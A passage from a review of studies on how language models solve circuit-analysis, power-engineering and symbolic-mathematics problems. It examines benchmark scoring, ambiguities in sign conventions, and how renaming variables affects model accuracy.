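Akbari and colleagues conclude that the models rely on eliminating options and matching remembered patterns, and that their performance collapses when they must derive something new. Gemini's multiple-choice scores are weak evidence for this. With five options, a model that can solve 70% of the problems and guesses the rest at random would score about 76%, so guessing could explain more than half of Gemini's ten-point advantage.

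The much larger fall to 19% has several possible causes. The generated circuits are new to the models, but they also have unfamiliar layouts and up to about 15 components. They require a complete formula, whereas many textbook problems ask for a number. Marking also differed, with Gemini 2.5 Flash judging the open-ended textbook answers and SymPy judging the answers for generated circuits. All models had a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, which may have cut off long derivations.

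Every problem also came with a drawing. In a separate test of reading circuit connections, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100%, Claude Sonnet 4 88% and GPT-4o 70%. Misread drawings could explain some of GPT-4o's failures, but probably fewer of Gemini's.

Some of the failures may be disagreements about notation. One generated problem asks for the voltage of a node in a circuit with one source, labelled V1, and several resistors. The reference answer is

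V1(R5 + R6)/(s(R1 + R5 + R6)).

Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer matches the reference except that it lacks the factor of 1/s. If V1 is the height of a voltage that switches on at time zero and stays constant, the source becomes V1/s in the equations, and the reference is right. If V1 already stands for the source's voltage as a function of s, Gemini's answer is right. The question doesn't specify which meaning applies, and the model is required to use only the labels in the diagram. In another published example, with an op-amp (a high-gain amplifier treated as a single component), a different model's answer also matches the reference except for this factor of 1/s. Both models' answers fail the SymPy check.

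A transfer function avoids the problem because dividing output by input cancels the factor. Gemini scored 38% on transfer functions but 13% in the transient response category, which appears to contain the questions about node voltages. The ambiguity may also help explain why, on the simplest circuits, those made only of resistors, Gemini solved 77% of the open-ended textbook problems but 3.49% of the generated ones, its lowest score on any type of generated circuit. The published scores don't show how many answers failed for this reason alone.

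The labels and totals also contain errors. *AutoVSR* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) corrected inaccurate labels before reusing the generated problems. Gemini's overall score is given as 19.06%, but its scores on the separate circuit types average 13.4% when weighted by the number of circuits of each type. The same calculation reproduces both of its textbook scores to within rounding.

The fall is too large to dismiss, and it affected every model tested. But the circuits were unfamiliar, the tasks were harder, the marking was stricter and at least one convention was unclear, so we can't tell from it how much of the models' textbook success came from memory.

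### Where 100 derivations failed

To find where the derivations went wrong, Akbari and colleagues examined 100 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempts to derive a transfer function. They split the derivation into the steps of the voltage divider method, which multiplies the input by the ratio of the output impedance to the total impedance.

| Step | Correct |
|---|---|
| Identify the components | 97% |
| Assign each component's impedance | 95% |
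| Calculate the total impedance | 81% (55% in the text) |
| Derive the output impedance | 8% |
| Form the ratio of impedances | 39% |
| Simplify to the final transfer function | 55% |

The output impedance is not much of a bottleneck, although Akbari and colleagues identify it as the main one. Of the 100 attempts, 55 produced a correct final formula, and at least 47 of those did so even though the output impedance was wrong or missing.

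Akbari and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes takes a different route from a human solver. One such route is nodal analysis, which we used above to derive the result for the two RC sections. That derivation did not require an output impedance, and a single voltage divider could not have solved the circuit. If Gemini often worked this way, the 8% measures how rarely it followed the expected method.

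The term "output impedance" may also have caused confusion because it can refer to two different quantities, and a model asked for one could correctly calculate the other. In a voltage divider, the relevant impedance is the one between the output and ground, which is 1/(sC) for a single RC section. Electronics textbooks usually use the term for the impedance looking back into the circuit from the load with the source set to zero, which is R/(1 + sRC) for the same section.

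The figures for the early steps are more reliable. Gemini almost always recognised the components and wrote the right impedances, so most of its errors came later, when it combined the impedances according to the connections in the circuit. The 100 attempts were easier than average, since Gemini scored 55% on them but 38% on all the transfer function problems.

### Letters or polynomials in the blocks

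Akbari and colleagues tried to separate the structure of a feedback system from the algebra by giving the models block diagrams in two versions. In one, the blocks have abstract labels such as G₁ and H₁, and in the other they contain explicit fractions such as 10/(s + 5). Both versions need Mason's formula or an equivalent method, but the explicit version also requires multiplying and combining polynomials.

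Claude Sonnet 4 solved 28.51% of the abstract version and 7.89% of the version with explicit fractions. GLM-4.5V fell from 17.98% to 5.70%, and Gemma 3 27B from 12.72% to 4.82%. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the algebra, rather than the layout of the loops, limits all the models. The results for these three models fit that conclusion, but GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL did better with explicit fractions, one slightly and the other clearly.

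That explanation also fits the strongest model poorly. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 39.04% of the abstract version and 35.96% of the explicit one, a gap of seven diagrams out of 228 that chance could easily produce. With abstract labels there are no polynomials to multiply, yet Gemini still failed on about six diagrams in ten. Most of its errors must therefore come from reading the diagram, finding the paths and loops, or keeping track of signs.

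The generator chooses the signs at the summing junctions at random, so a diagram may have positive feedback where textbooks usually show negative feedback. In the one block diagram for which the paper prints the models' answers, the correct formula simplifies to

−10(s + 2)/((s + 1)²(s + 2) − 50).

All six printed answers have a positive numerator, and three add 50 in the denominator where the reference answer subtracts it. These signs look like the result of habitually assuming negative feedback. But four of the answers also contain a factor of s + 3 that the reference lacks, so either several models misread the drawing in a similar way or the reference is wrong.

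### Algebra without a circuit

The ASyMOB benchmark tests only symbolic mathematics, with no drawings, components or reference directions. Shalyt and colleagues started with 100 university-level problems on integrals, limits, series, differential equations and hypergeometric functions (special functions defined by infinite series). They then made small changes to each problem without changing the solution method. The first version had 17,092 tasks, and the version published at the ICML conference in 2026 has 35,368.

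One kind of change adds letters. For example, the integral

∫x²eˣ dx = eˣ(x² − 2x + 2)

becomes

∫x²e^(Fx) dx = e^(Fx)(F²x² − 2Fx + 2)/F³.

Both integrals require integration by parts, but in the second the solver must also carry the right power of F through every term. Setting F to 1 restores the original. Other variants replace the letters with numbers of up to ten digits, or insert expressions that equal 1, such as sin²(−Ax) + cos²(Ax). These expressions imitate the clutter that builds up in the middle of a long derivation.

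The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model solved on its first attempt. All the columns except the last are for runs without code.

| Model | Original | Letters added | Numbers added | Expressions equal to 1 added | All tasks | All tasks, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | 75.9 | 72.6 | 84.7 | 78.5 | 69.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 78.8 | 76.7 | 80.1 | 78.3 | – |
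| o4-mini | 95 | 71.8 | 78.1 | 79.0 | 78.1 | 76.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87 | 69.7 | 64.1 | 53.4 | 54.9 | 58.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 38.7 | 48.9 | 46.2 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 34.5 | 32.3 | 9.3 | 16.8 | 35.3 |
| SymPy alone | 100 | 56.7 | 65.2 | 21.9 | 39.2 | – |

In ASyMOB, adding letters to the problems lowered the three best models' scores by between 15 and 23 percentage points. The problem statement already contains the whole expression, so a misread circuit or a wrong Kirchhoff equation can't be the cause. Manipulating symbols was therefore a source of error in the reasoning models of early 2025. This drop can't be applied directly to circuits, because deriving a transfer function needs only addition, multiplication and division of polynomials, which is simpler than most of ASyMOB's mathematics.

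Shalyt and colleagues attribute much of the fall to memorised patterns. Their best evidence comes from variants that replace every added letter with the number 1. These variants are mathematically identical to the original problems and only slightly longer, so they should hardly affect a solver who understands the problem, yet in some cases the success rate fell by half or more.

Memory doesn't fully explain the failures, however. In another experiment, the prompt included the original problem and its answer. This raised GPT-4o's success rate by 27% on the variants that contain only ones, but by an average of only 5.1% on a harder set with added letters or three-digit numbers. If the model had mainly lacked a remembered solution, seeing one should have helped more on the harder set. Carrying the extra symbols through the calculation seems to be difficult in itself.

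Access to code helped the weaker models most. GPT-4o's score on the original problems rose from 40% to 76%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's score across all tasks fell by nine points. Shalyt and colleagues suggest that when strong models fail on a problem, a simple call to SymPy usually fails too. SymPy solved all the original problems, as expected, because they had used computer algebra to validate them.

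A test with newer models had a different result. Snopov and Magai gave 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, 133 research-level mathematics problems with and without SageMath, a computer algebra system. All 15 did better with SageMath, by 9.7 percentage points on average. GPT-5.5's score rose from 67.7% to 75.2%. The two results don't contradict each other, because Snopov and Magai selected problems suited to computation and let the models call SageMath up to 15 times per problem and look up its documentation.

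### Newer models on circuits

ASyMOB's published scores cover models only up to 2025, but newer models have made progress on circuit problems. Xiao and colleagues report that on 100 of the relabelled CircuitSense problems, Gemini 3 Pro scored 52.4% without tools, GPT-5 45.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 26.2%.

Scores on textbook problems are much higher. *CircuitReason-1k* (Yang, An and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,000 problems with circuit diagrams. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 84.8% of them, including 50 of the 55 that involved deriving expressions or reasoning about waveforms. The open-weight models Qwen3.5-122B and Kimi K2.6 scored 84.3% and 84.0% overall, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 64.4%. The problems come from published textbooks and problem collections, so the models may have seen some of them in training, and their scores don't show how well they would handle newly generated circuits.

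Yang and colleagues also sorted the problems by how many steps depend on earlier ones. All nine models did worse on the longest chains than on routine multi-step problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, fell from 88.1% to 80.1%. But length isn't the only source of difficulty. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.6 did better on the longest chains than on problems that needed a short, direct derivation. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 80.4% of the problems with the longest chains and 75.3% of those with short derivations.

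Some of the published failures are mistakes near the end of a solution. One answer gave an intermediate current of 1 A instead of the requested current down through a shared branch, which was 3 A. Another omitted a factor of one half and gave 25 W instead of 12.5 W, as can happen when a solver mistakes peak values for rms values. A third left out the last requested calculation. Yang and colleagues don't count how often each type of error occurred, so these examples can't show whether late mistakes are now more common than setup errors.

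## Do the same errors appear in coursework and other branches of engineering?

University coursework resembles what people ask language models more closely than a purpose-built benchmark does. But the causes of errors are harder to identify in coursework, because two homework problems usually differ in circuit, drawing and topic as well as in notation. Coursework studies can still show which errors occur in ordinary use and whether the people who rely on the answers notice them.

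### Textbook circuit problems

In *Systematic and Quantitative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Electrical Circuit Analysis*, Opara, Guo and Chen (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.1 on 360 problems from a standard textbook, 20 from each of its 18 chapters. They told each model to solve the problems step by step and gave it one attempt at each. They ran the tests in 2025 and presented the results at the 2026 conference of the American Society for Engineering Education.

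One person graded the answers from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent) on up to six skills: reading the circuit diagram, setting out the steps, choosing formulas, analysing the circuit, calculating accurately and reading plots. A problem's score is the average over the skills it requires.

| Topic (chapters) | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic laws and methods (1–4) | 3.84 | 3.70 | 2.68 |
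| Op-amps, capacitors, inductors, transients (5–8) | 3.82 | 3.80 | 3.01 |
| Steady alternating current (9–10) | 3.84 | 3.87 | 3.67 |
| Three-phase circuits, Laplace transforms, filters (11–15) | 3.91 | 3.93 | 3.85 |
| Fourier methods, two-port circuits (16–18) | 3.81 | 3.89 | 3.22 |
| All problems | 3.85 | 3.83 | 3.28 |

Opara and colleagues conclude that all three models do best on the mathematically advanced chapters and worst on the basics, and suggest that the models lack physical intuition. GPT-5 doesn't fit this pattern, since it scored lowest on the last group of chapters. Grok does, but circuit diagrams may be a simpler explanation for its results. Guo, Opara and Chen (2026) averaged the scores for steps, formulas and accuracy on the same problems in a companion analysis, *Evaluation of Generative AI Models to Support Student Critical Thinking*. Grok scored 3.89 on problems without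 an image and 2.99 on those with a circuit diagram, while GPT-5 fell only from 3.96 to 3.78.

Neither study counts sign errors. GPT-5 scored 3.92 for choosing formulas and 3.73 for calculating accurately, its lowest mark, but a wrong sign, a wrong unit or an arithmetic slip could each lower the accuracy score. Averaging across skills also reduces the effect of these errors. An answer that earns a 4 on four skills and a 2 for accuracy still averages 3.6, whereas CircuChain fails any answer with a wrong sign. GPT-5's average of 3.85 out of 4 is therefore compatible with its 66% on CircuChain.

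The topic closest to reference directions is Kirchhoff's laws, where GPT-5 scored 3.93, Gemini 3.33 and Grok 2.19. Only 14 problems covered it. The difference between GPT-5 and Gemini was significant at the 5% level, but Guo and colleagues compared 27 topics, and chance alone would produce about one such result. The scores also don't show whether Gemini lost points on signs.

All the problems come from a published textbook, and their solutions are online. Opara and colleagues saw Grok find the exact solution on a homework site during its web search and sometimes still give a wrong answer.

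### How the hard topics changed places

The study's conference abstract contradicts the final paper on which topics are hard. The abstract covers only GPT-5 and Gemini, and reports that both struggled with the Laplace transform, the Fourier transform and balanced three-phase circuits. In the final paper, GPT-5 scores 3.96 on three-phase circuits and Gemini gets a perfect 4.00 on the Fourier transform.

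The likely cause is that the averages included the zeros the grader recorded for skills a problem didn't require. If so, a perfect answer to a text-only problem, which involves three of the six skills, averages (4 + 4 + 4)/6 = 2.0. A perfect answer to a problem with a circuit diagram but no plot, which involves five, averages 3.33. Chapters with few diagrams would then look hard however well the models did. In the abstract, GPT-5 scores 3.28 on simple transient circuits and 2.47 on Fourier series, which fits this explanation. The final paper leaves the zeros out.

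In the companion paper, the same issue probably made the easiest problems look like the hardest. Guo and colleagues sorted the problems into clusters by score and found 103 that seemed hard for all three models, with an average of 1.97. They advise teachers to have students check answers to such problems with particular care. The models scored between 3.89 and 3.96 out of 4 on the 107 problems without an image, but counting zeros would lower the average for those problems to about 1.96, close to the cluster's average.

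### Grading students' homework

A model that is given the correct solution can grade homework without solving the circuit, but it must recognise when a student's answer matches the reference in a different notation. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Homework Assessment in Circuit Analysis*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) gave three models 283 solutions that 37 Georgia Tech students had written to 119 textbook problems. The models received typed versions of each student's solution and the official one, without the problem statement or the diagram. A former teaching assistant on the course checked the models' comments on completeness, method, final answer, arithmetic and units.

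On average, 52% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's assessments were correct, compared with 89% of GPT-4o's and 85% of Llama 3 70B's. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores are out of date, but the kinds of error are still instructive. GPT-4o marked −3 sin(2t + 30°) wrong because the official answer was 3 cos(2t + 120°), which is the same function. It also called one solution incomplete for not discussing the passive sign convention, although the student had calculated everything the problem asked for.

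In another case, the official solution had i1 = −2 A and i2 = −3 A, and the student had i1 = 3 A and i2 = 2 A. GPT-4o reported arithmetic errors, but Chen and colleagues explain that the student had swapped the names of the two currents. The signs are also opposite, so the student must have defined both currents in the opposite direction. GPT-4o had no diagram to check this against. Its instructions were also hard to reconcile, since it was supposed to accept different variable notation but require the signs of all numbers to be correct.

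Chen, Xie and colleagues (2025) followed up with *Enhancing Large Language Models for Automated Homework Assessment in Undergraduate Circuit Analysis*, in which they split the grading into separate steps, described each problem in words and added hints about GPT-4o's known mistakes. GPT-4o then assessed 85 of 87 solutions correctly in every respect, up from 65. All 87 were on the course's most basic topics. The researchers wrote the hints after studying GPT-4o's errors on homework from the same course, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. None of the hints covered mismatched notation. The researchers advise fixing the notation in the problem statement, and their examples of improved answers do not include the swapped currents.

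### Errors in power-system exams

Power engineering adds another signed quantity, reactive power. In an alternating-current circuit, active power P, measured in watts, does useful work. Reactive power Q, measured in volt-amperes reactive (VAr), flows back and forth between the source and the circuit's inductors and capacitors. By the usual convention, an inductor consumes positive Q and a capacitor supplies it. The power factor, P/√(P² + Q²), equals 1 when the source supplies no reactive power.

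*VArsity* (2025) describes exams that Talkington and Molzahn set at Georgia Tech, in which students had to find and correct the errors in a ChatGPT solution. In the spring 2025 problem, a load takes 50 W, and its reactive power Q_d varies between −36 and 60 VAr. The designer can add an inductor that is always connected and a capacitor with a switch, and must make the lowest power factor as high as possible.

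The answer from OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, used an inductor that consumes 36 VAr and a capacitor that supplies 96 VAr. The source then supplies Q_d + 36 VAr with the switch open and Q_d − 60 VAr with it closed. This gives a perfect power factor at both ends of the range of Q_d, but at Q_d = 12 VAr the source exchanges 48 VAr with the circuit in either switch position, and the power factor falls to 0.72. With a 12 VAr inductor and a 48 VAr capacitor, the source supplies Q_d + 12 VAr with the switch open and Q_d − 36 VAr with it closed. Using the better switch position for each load then keeps the exchange to at most 24 VAr and the power factor to at least 0.90.

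Besides choosing a poor design, o1 misstated the range of reactive power that design would leave and wrongly claimed that no better design was possible. Its equations for the reactive power were correct, including their signs, and none of the three errors involved a sign, a unit or a formula.

In autumn 2023, GPT-4 made more basic mistakes on a related problem with a 10 kV source and a load that changed over the day. Talkington and Molzahn flagged eleven points in its solution, some of which repeat or follow from earlier ones.

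| Kind of error | Examples from GPT-4's solution |
|---|---|
| Sign or phase | Gave a capacitor's reactance as positive; left the conjugate out of the impedance formula |
| Power of ten | Gave 2,500 Ω for an impedance of 2.5 Ω, and 4,167 Ω for a reactance of about 4.167 Ω |
| Formula | Calculated a reactance as Q/(2πf); subtracted the reactances of capacitors in parallel |
| Reading or strategy | Ignored the fixed capacitor in the evening; aimed for a power factor of 0.9 when a higher one was possible |

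Omitting the conjugate is the same kind of error as omitting the star in the phasor formula for complex power. A load of 10 + j5 MVA at 10 kV has an impedance of |V|²/S* = 8 + j4 Ω. Without the star, the result is 8 − j4 Ω, which turns an inductive load into a capacitive one. GPT-4 dropped the phase angle and got 10 Ω.

The positive reactance is less clearly an error. Some engineers write a capacitor's reactance as a negative number, and others write it as positive and put the minus sign in the formula for Q. The exam problem didn't specify which to use. o1 used positive reactances in its 2025 solution, and Talkington and Molzahn did not count that as an error.

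Their own answer key shows how easy it is to get such conventions wrong. They label the source's power factor "leading" when the source supplies reactive power. Engineers normally call that case lagging, as Talkington and Molzahn do for the 10 + j5 MVA load. "Leading" would be correct only if the source's current were defined as entering its plus terminal, and the key doesn't specify that convention.

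Another problem was to write the power-flow equations of a three-bus network in per-unit values, which express each quantity as a fraction of a chosen base value. GPT-4 used resistances and reactances where the equations needed conductances and susceptances, left out one of the lines and treated given values as unknowns. All the values were already in per unit, so the problem doesn't test whether a model can scale them. OpenAI's o3, released at the end of the spring 2025 semester, solved both power-factor problems essentially correctly but still made many computational errors in the power-flow equations.

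### Do students notice?

The students had trouble spotting o1's errors. Of 30 students, 11 identified all three errors, 5 found two, 7 found one and 7 found none. One student solved the problem independently, got the same wrong answer as ChatGPT and didn't know how to proceed. In 2023, 21 of 28 students had found all or nearly all of GPT-4's errors, although 18 could not produce a fully correct solution. The comparison is rough because the two classes had different students and problems, but it's plausible that a reasonable-looking design with correct algebra is harder to fault than an impedance that is a thousand times too large.

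*Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026) reports a more encouraging result with shorter problems. In the study, 38 engineering students judged GPT-5.1's answers to four multiple-choice questions about mechanics and electromagnetism, each presented with a brief explanation from the model. Two of the answers were wrong. The students accepted a wrong answer in 6 of 76 judgements (7.9%) and rejected a right one in 16 of 76 (21.1%). One sentence in the paper reverses this comparison and describes the students as worse at rejecting wrong answers.

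These questions were about physical concepts, and none tested a sign convention. The students also knew they were looking for errors, whereas someone using a chatbot for homework may not be. Students did slightly worse if they used AI more often (a correlation of −0.36), but four questions per student are too few to measure individual skill well.

To choose the questions, Deutsch and Oca had given GPT-5.1 screenshots of 46 concept questions, 100 times each at temperature 1, and required a single-letter answer. It answered 76% correctly in mechanics and 57% in electromagnetism. On two of the mechanics questions it chose the same wrong option all 100 times, so a student who checked the answer by asking the model again would not catch the error.

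### Heat shields and the choice of formula

In some other fields, much of the work is knowing which formula applies. *TPS-CalcBench* (Zheng, Qiao and Huang, 2026) tested models on 420 problems from a graduate textbook on hypersonic flight, which is flight at more than about five times the speed of sound. Engineers use such calculations to estimate, for example, how much heat reaches a vehicle's heat shield. The models had no tools in the main test. The models discussed below came out in late 2025.

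| Model | Answer within 1% | Off by half or more, or missing | Correct unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 51.9% | 9.3% | 87.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.9% | 19.3% | 85.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.6% | 23.3% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 52.1% | 52.6% |

The benchmark measures the error as |answer − reference|/|reference|. An answer with the right magnitude and the wrong sign is off by 200%, so it falls into the worst group with answers that are wrong in other ways. Units get a separate mark that doesn't affect the number's score. GPT-5.2 gave no usable answer to 5% of the problems, which probably accounts for part of its shortfall on units.

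Gemini 3 Pro also scored the steps of each solution on eight criteria and labelled the main errors. The most common label was a wrong choice of formula, at about 18%, and about 14% were invented laws, constants or contexts. There was no label for sign errors. The percentages are also uncertain, because many of Gemini's replies were cut off before the labels. For GPT-5.2, 160 of the 400 judged solutions have only an overall score.

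Scoring the steps catches errors that checking only the final answer would miss. One problem is to prove that, at very high speeds, the pressure coefficient on a body stops depending on the Mach number, the ratio of the body's speed to the speed of sound. GPT-5.2 reached the required conclusion with a theory that holds only at moderate supersonic speeds, and the judge gave the solution 20 out of 100. Across all the problems, 12.6% of GPT-5.2's solutions had an answer within 10% of the reference but a low score for the reasoning.

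Zheng and colleagues conclude that choosing formulas is a much bigger obstacle than arithmetic. They tested this by giving two models either a Python calculator or a one-page sheet of common formulas. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the sheet raised the share of answers within 1% from 33.3% to 40.5%, and the calculator raised it to 38.1%. GPT-5.2 gained more from the calculator, which raised its share from 52.4% to 57.1%, than from the sheet, which raised it to 54.8%. Since the calculator did not help with choosing formulas, arithmetic was still making some of the stronger model's answers less precise.

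### Testing a convention outside circuits

Structural engineers choose which bending moments count as positive, much as circuit analysts choose the direction of a mesh current. A 4 m beam that rests on supports at its ends and carries 10 kN in the middle has a bending moment of magnitude 10 kN·m at its centre. The value is +10 if moments that make the beam sag count as positive, and −10 if they count as negative. A controlled test would give a model the same beam under both conventions and check whether only the sign of the answer changed.

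There seems to be no published test of this kind for bending moments. *SoM-1K* (2025), a benchmark on the strength of materials, includes an expert review of 100 problems that no model solved, and one of its examples has a wrong sign. The review sorts errors into knowledge, calculation, information extraction and other, so it can't distinguish a misapplied sign convention from a misunderstood load.

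The same design would suit robotics, where programs often store a rotation as a quaternion, a list of four numbers. Three of them relate to the axis of rotation, and the fourth, w, depends only on the angle. Some programs list w first and others list it last. With w first, (0.707, 0, 0, 0.707) is a quarter turn about the z axis, but with w last it is a quarter turn about the x axis. Both are valid rotations, so no one could spot a mix-up from the numbers alone.

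In control engineering, a test could redefine the error signal, which most textbooks define as the target minus the measured value. If a problem defines it as the measured value minus the target, the controller's gain must change sign to keep the system's behavior the same. A model that kept the textbook sign for the gain would turn negative feedback into positive feedback.

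## Does renaming the symbols change the answer?

Renaming symbols changes only their labels, so the correct answer stays the same. Reversing the definition of an error signal does change the answer, because the symbol then means something different. If a model solves a problem with one set of names and fails with another, the mathematics can't explain the failure. Renaming tests therefore show how well a model keeps track of which name stands for which quantity.

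### Names and roles

If we write p for i1 and q for i2 in the two-mesh circuit, the equations become 6p − 4q = 10 and −4p + 6q = −20, and the solution is p = −1 A and q = −4 A, the same two currents as before. Logicians call two such versions alpha-equivalent. Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, define the term by separating variables, which can exchange names with one another, from symbols such as +, which keep a fixed meaning. A renaming must also be one-to-one. If both currents became p, the equations would read 2p = 10 and 2p = −20, which cannot both be true.

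A solver has to keep track of what each symbol stands for. Here p is the clockwise current in the left mesh and q is the clockwise current in the right one. The solver needs to know this when writing the equations and when reporting the results, but not during the algebra in between. Someone who mixes up the symbols at the end will report p = −4 A and q = −1 A, even if the calculation was correct.

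### Early tests on programs

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) tests how renaming variables affects AlphaCode, a model that writes programs for competition problems. The researchers replaced up to six variable names in each problem with other names from the same problem. They either replaced each name the same way throughout, which left the problem unchanged, or chose a new replacement at every appearance, which made it meaningless.

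The smallest model, with 300 million parameters, did about as well with consistent or inconsistent renaming as on the original problems. This is a sign of weakness, because a solver that uses the names should fail when they stop making sense. Larger models lost less from consistent renaming than from inconsistent renaming, as expected if they were tracking the variables. They still solved some of the meaningless problems, presumably by using other clues in the text.

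Shirafuji, Watanobe and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Robustness of Large Language Models for Solving Programming Problems*, tested three kinds of renaming on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. They used nine or ten introductory problems for each kind and had Codex generate 20 programs per problem.

| New names | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| Long random strings | 54.9% | 34.0% |
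| The problem's own names, shuffled | 52.0% | 32.8% |
| a, b, c and so on | 54.6% | 42.0% |

Shuffling could make H the width and W the height, which would explain a loss. Codex also lost about 13 points when the names were a, b and c, which aren't misleading, so the original names had apparently been giving it useful hints. These results come from a handful of problems and a model that is long out of date. Shirafuji and colleagues found that the newer ChatGPT was much less sensitive to a problem's formatting, but they ran the renaming test only on Codex.

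Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, looked for the roles of program variables inside five open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They sorted the variables into eleven roles, such as a counter that steps through predictable values or a variable that holds the best value found so far. They then trained probes, or simple classifiers, to predict a variable's role from the model's internal activity.

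The probes ranked a variable that had a given role above one that lacked it about 91% of the time. Replacing the variable names with neutral ones lowered this figure by only 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points, while a classifier given only the names fell from 60% to 49%, chance level. The models' internal activity therefore carries information about a variable's role as well as its name. This doesn't prove that the models use the information. When Vasson and colleagues altered the activity to induce a different role, the resulting programs often stopped working.

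### 1,051 competition problems under new names

In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) tested renaming on much harder problems. Their benchmark, PutnamGAP, contains 1,051 problems set between 1938 and 2024 in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates. About three quarters of them ask for a proof. OpenAI's o3 generated new names for the variables and given quantities in each problem, and a program rejected any name already used in that problem. Constants such as π kept their symbols.

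One problem from 1938 asks for the best shape for a buoy made of a cylinder and two equal cones, each as tall as the cylinder. For a fixed surface area, the volume should be as large as possible. With radius r and height h, the volume formula appears in five versions:

| Names | Formula |
|---|---|
| Original | V = (5/3)π · r² · h |
| Descriptive | volume = (5/3)π · radius² · altitude |
| Unrelated | calendar = (5/3)π · monument² · daybreak |
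| Misleading | surfacearea = (5/3)π · perimeterlength² · depthvalue |
| Garbled | mnbvcxza = (5/3)π · qzxwvtnp² · yrklsfhd |

In the misleading version, the volume is called "surfacearea" and the surface area is called "corevolume". The best ratio of height to radius is 2/√5, or about 0.89, regardless of the names.

PutnamGAP also includes a version of each problem with a different setting and answer but the same plan of proof. The rewritten buoy has one cone, half as tall as the cylinder, and a flat bottom that counts towards the surface area. The solver still writes down the area and volume, eliminates a variable, differentiates and checks the endpoints, but the best ratio is now about 1.55.

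The buoy problem illustrates the renamings well but can't test their effect, because its question describes the shape in words and contains no symbols. The models received the same question under all four renamings, and the new names appear only in the reference solution. Any other problems like this would make renaming look less harmful than it is, and Hao and colleagues don't report how many there are.

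The 18 models, all from 2025 or earlier, had one attempt at each version, and other language models graded the answers. The table shows each model's original score and how many percentage points it gained or lost.

| Model | Original | Descriptive | Unrelated | Misleading | Garbled | New setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (strongest) | 78.4% | −3.1 | −4.1 | −5.6 | −5.4 | −14.9 |
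| o3 | 51.5% | +1.3 | −3.8 | −2.0 | −4.7 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o mini (weakest) | 4.3% | −0.8 | −1.8 | −1.0 | −1.1 | −2.6 |
| Average of all 18 | 28.3% | −0.8 | −2.7 | −2.9 | −3.2 | −10.0 |

Renaming the symbols lowered the strongest model's score by 3 to 6 points, and a new setting lowered it by 15. GPT-4o mini lost fewer points only because its score was so low to begin with. It solved about 45 of the original problems and about 26 of those with unrelated names.

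Descriptive names caused no loss that was significant at the 5% level in any of the 18 models, while garbled names caused one in 8 models and new settings in 16. The published significance levels match a test that treats the two versions of a problem as unrelated, which can miss small but real losses. Still, unfamiliar wording alone doesn't explain the losses, because descriptive names change the text of a problem about as much as unrelated ones do. Misleading names did about as much harm as meaningless ones, which suggests that a name's apparent meaning seldom misled the models.

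Claude Opus 4 is a partial exception. Among problems it solved with the original names but failed after renaming, 63% of its answers were very short or broke off early when the new names were misleading, compared with 2% when they were descriptive. Some of its loss with misleading names therefore came from not working the problems through rather than from confusing the variables.

Renaming symbols also lowered scores on easier mathematics, though the size of the loss varied. Hao and colleagues tested six models on 159 of the harder problems from MATH, a widely used benchmark. Scores fell in all 12 combinations of model and renaming, eight of them significantly. The largest loss was 21.4 points, for GPT-4.1 nano with garbled names. The same model had lost only 2.2 points on the Putnam problems, but it had solved fewer than one in ten of those with the original names. On algebra word problems,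 one model's score fell from 93.6% to 90.9% with unrelated names and to 89.3% with garbled ones.

### A newer model and harder problems

Hao and colleagues later tested a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 100 of the problems. They compared versions with McNemar's test, which counts only the problems that the model got right in one version and wrong in the other.

| Change | Problems compared | Original | Changed | p-value |
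|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive names | 86 | 59.3% | 55.8% | 0.61 |
| Unrelated names | 86 | 58.1% | 53.5% | 0.48 |
| Misleading names | 87 | 58.6% | 50.6% | 0.19 |
| Garbled names | 85 | 58.8% | 47.1% | 0.02 |
| New setting | 76 | 56.6% | 32.9% | 0.001 |

The score fell by almost 12 points with garbled names, more than for any of the 18 older models on the Putnam problems, but this was a net change of ten problems. A p-value of 0.02 is only weak evidence when there are five comparisons, and the evidence for the result with new settings is much stronger.

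Hao and colleagues conclude that the main remaining weakness of strong models is carrying a proof plan into a new setting. But part of the loss occurs simply because many of the rewritten problems are harder. In the original buoy problem, the equation for the best radius contains only one power of r, while the rewritten version ends in a cubic equation. Another model compared all the pairs without seeing any scores and judged 487 of the 1,051 rewrites harder than the originals. On the 537 pairs it judged equally hard, the 18 models lost an average of 3.4 points from the new setting and up to 2.0 from renaming. A new setting still lowers scores more than renaming does, but the gap is much smaller than in the headline figures.

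Other rewordings that preserve the meaning can hurt performance far more than renaming symbols does. Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, examined models that write computer-checked proofs. Reordering the parts of a statement or rearranging its algebra could turn a theorem that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 nearly always proved into one it almost never proved.

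### Restoring a correct opening

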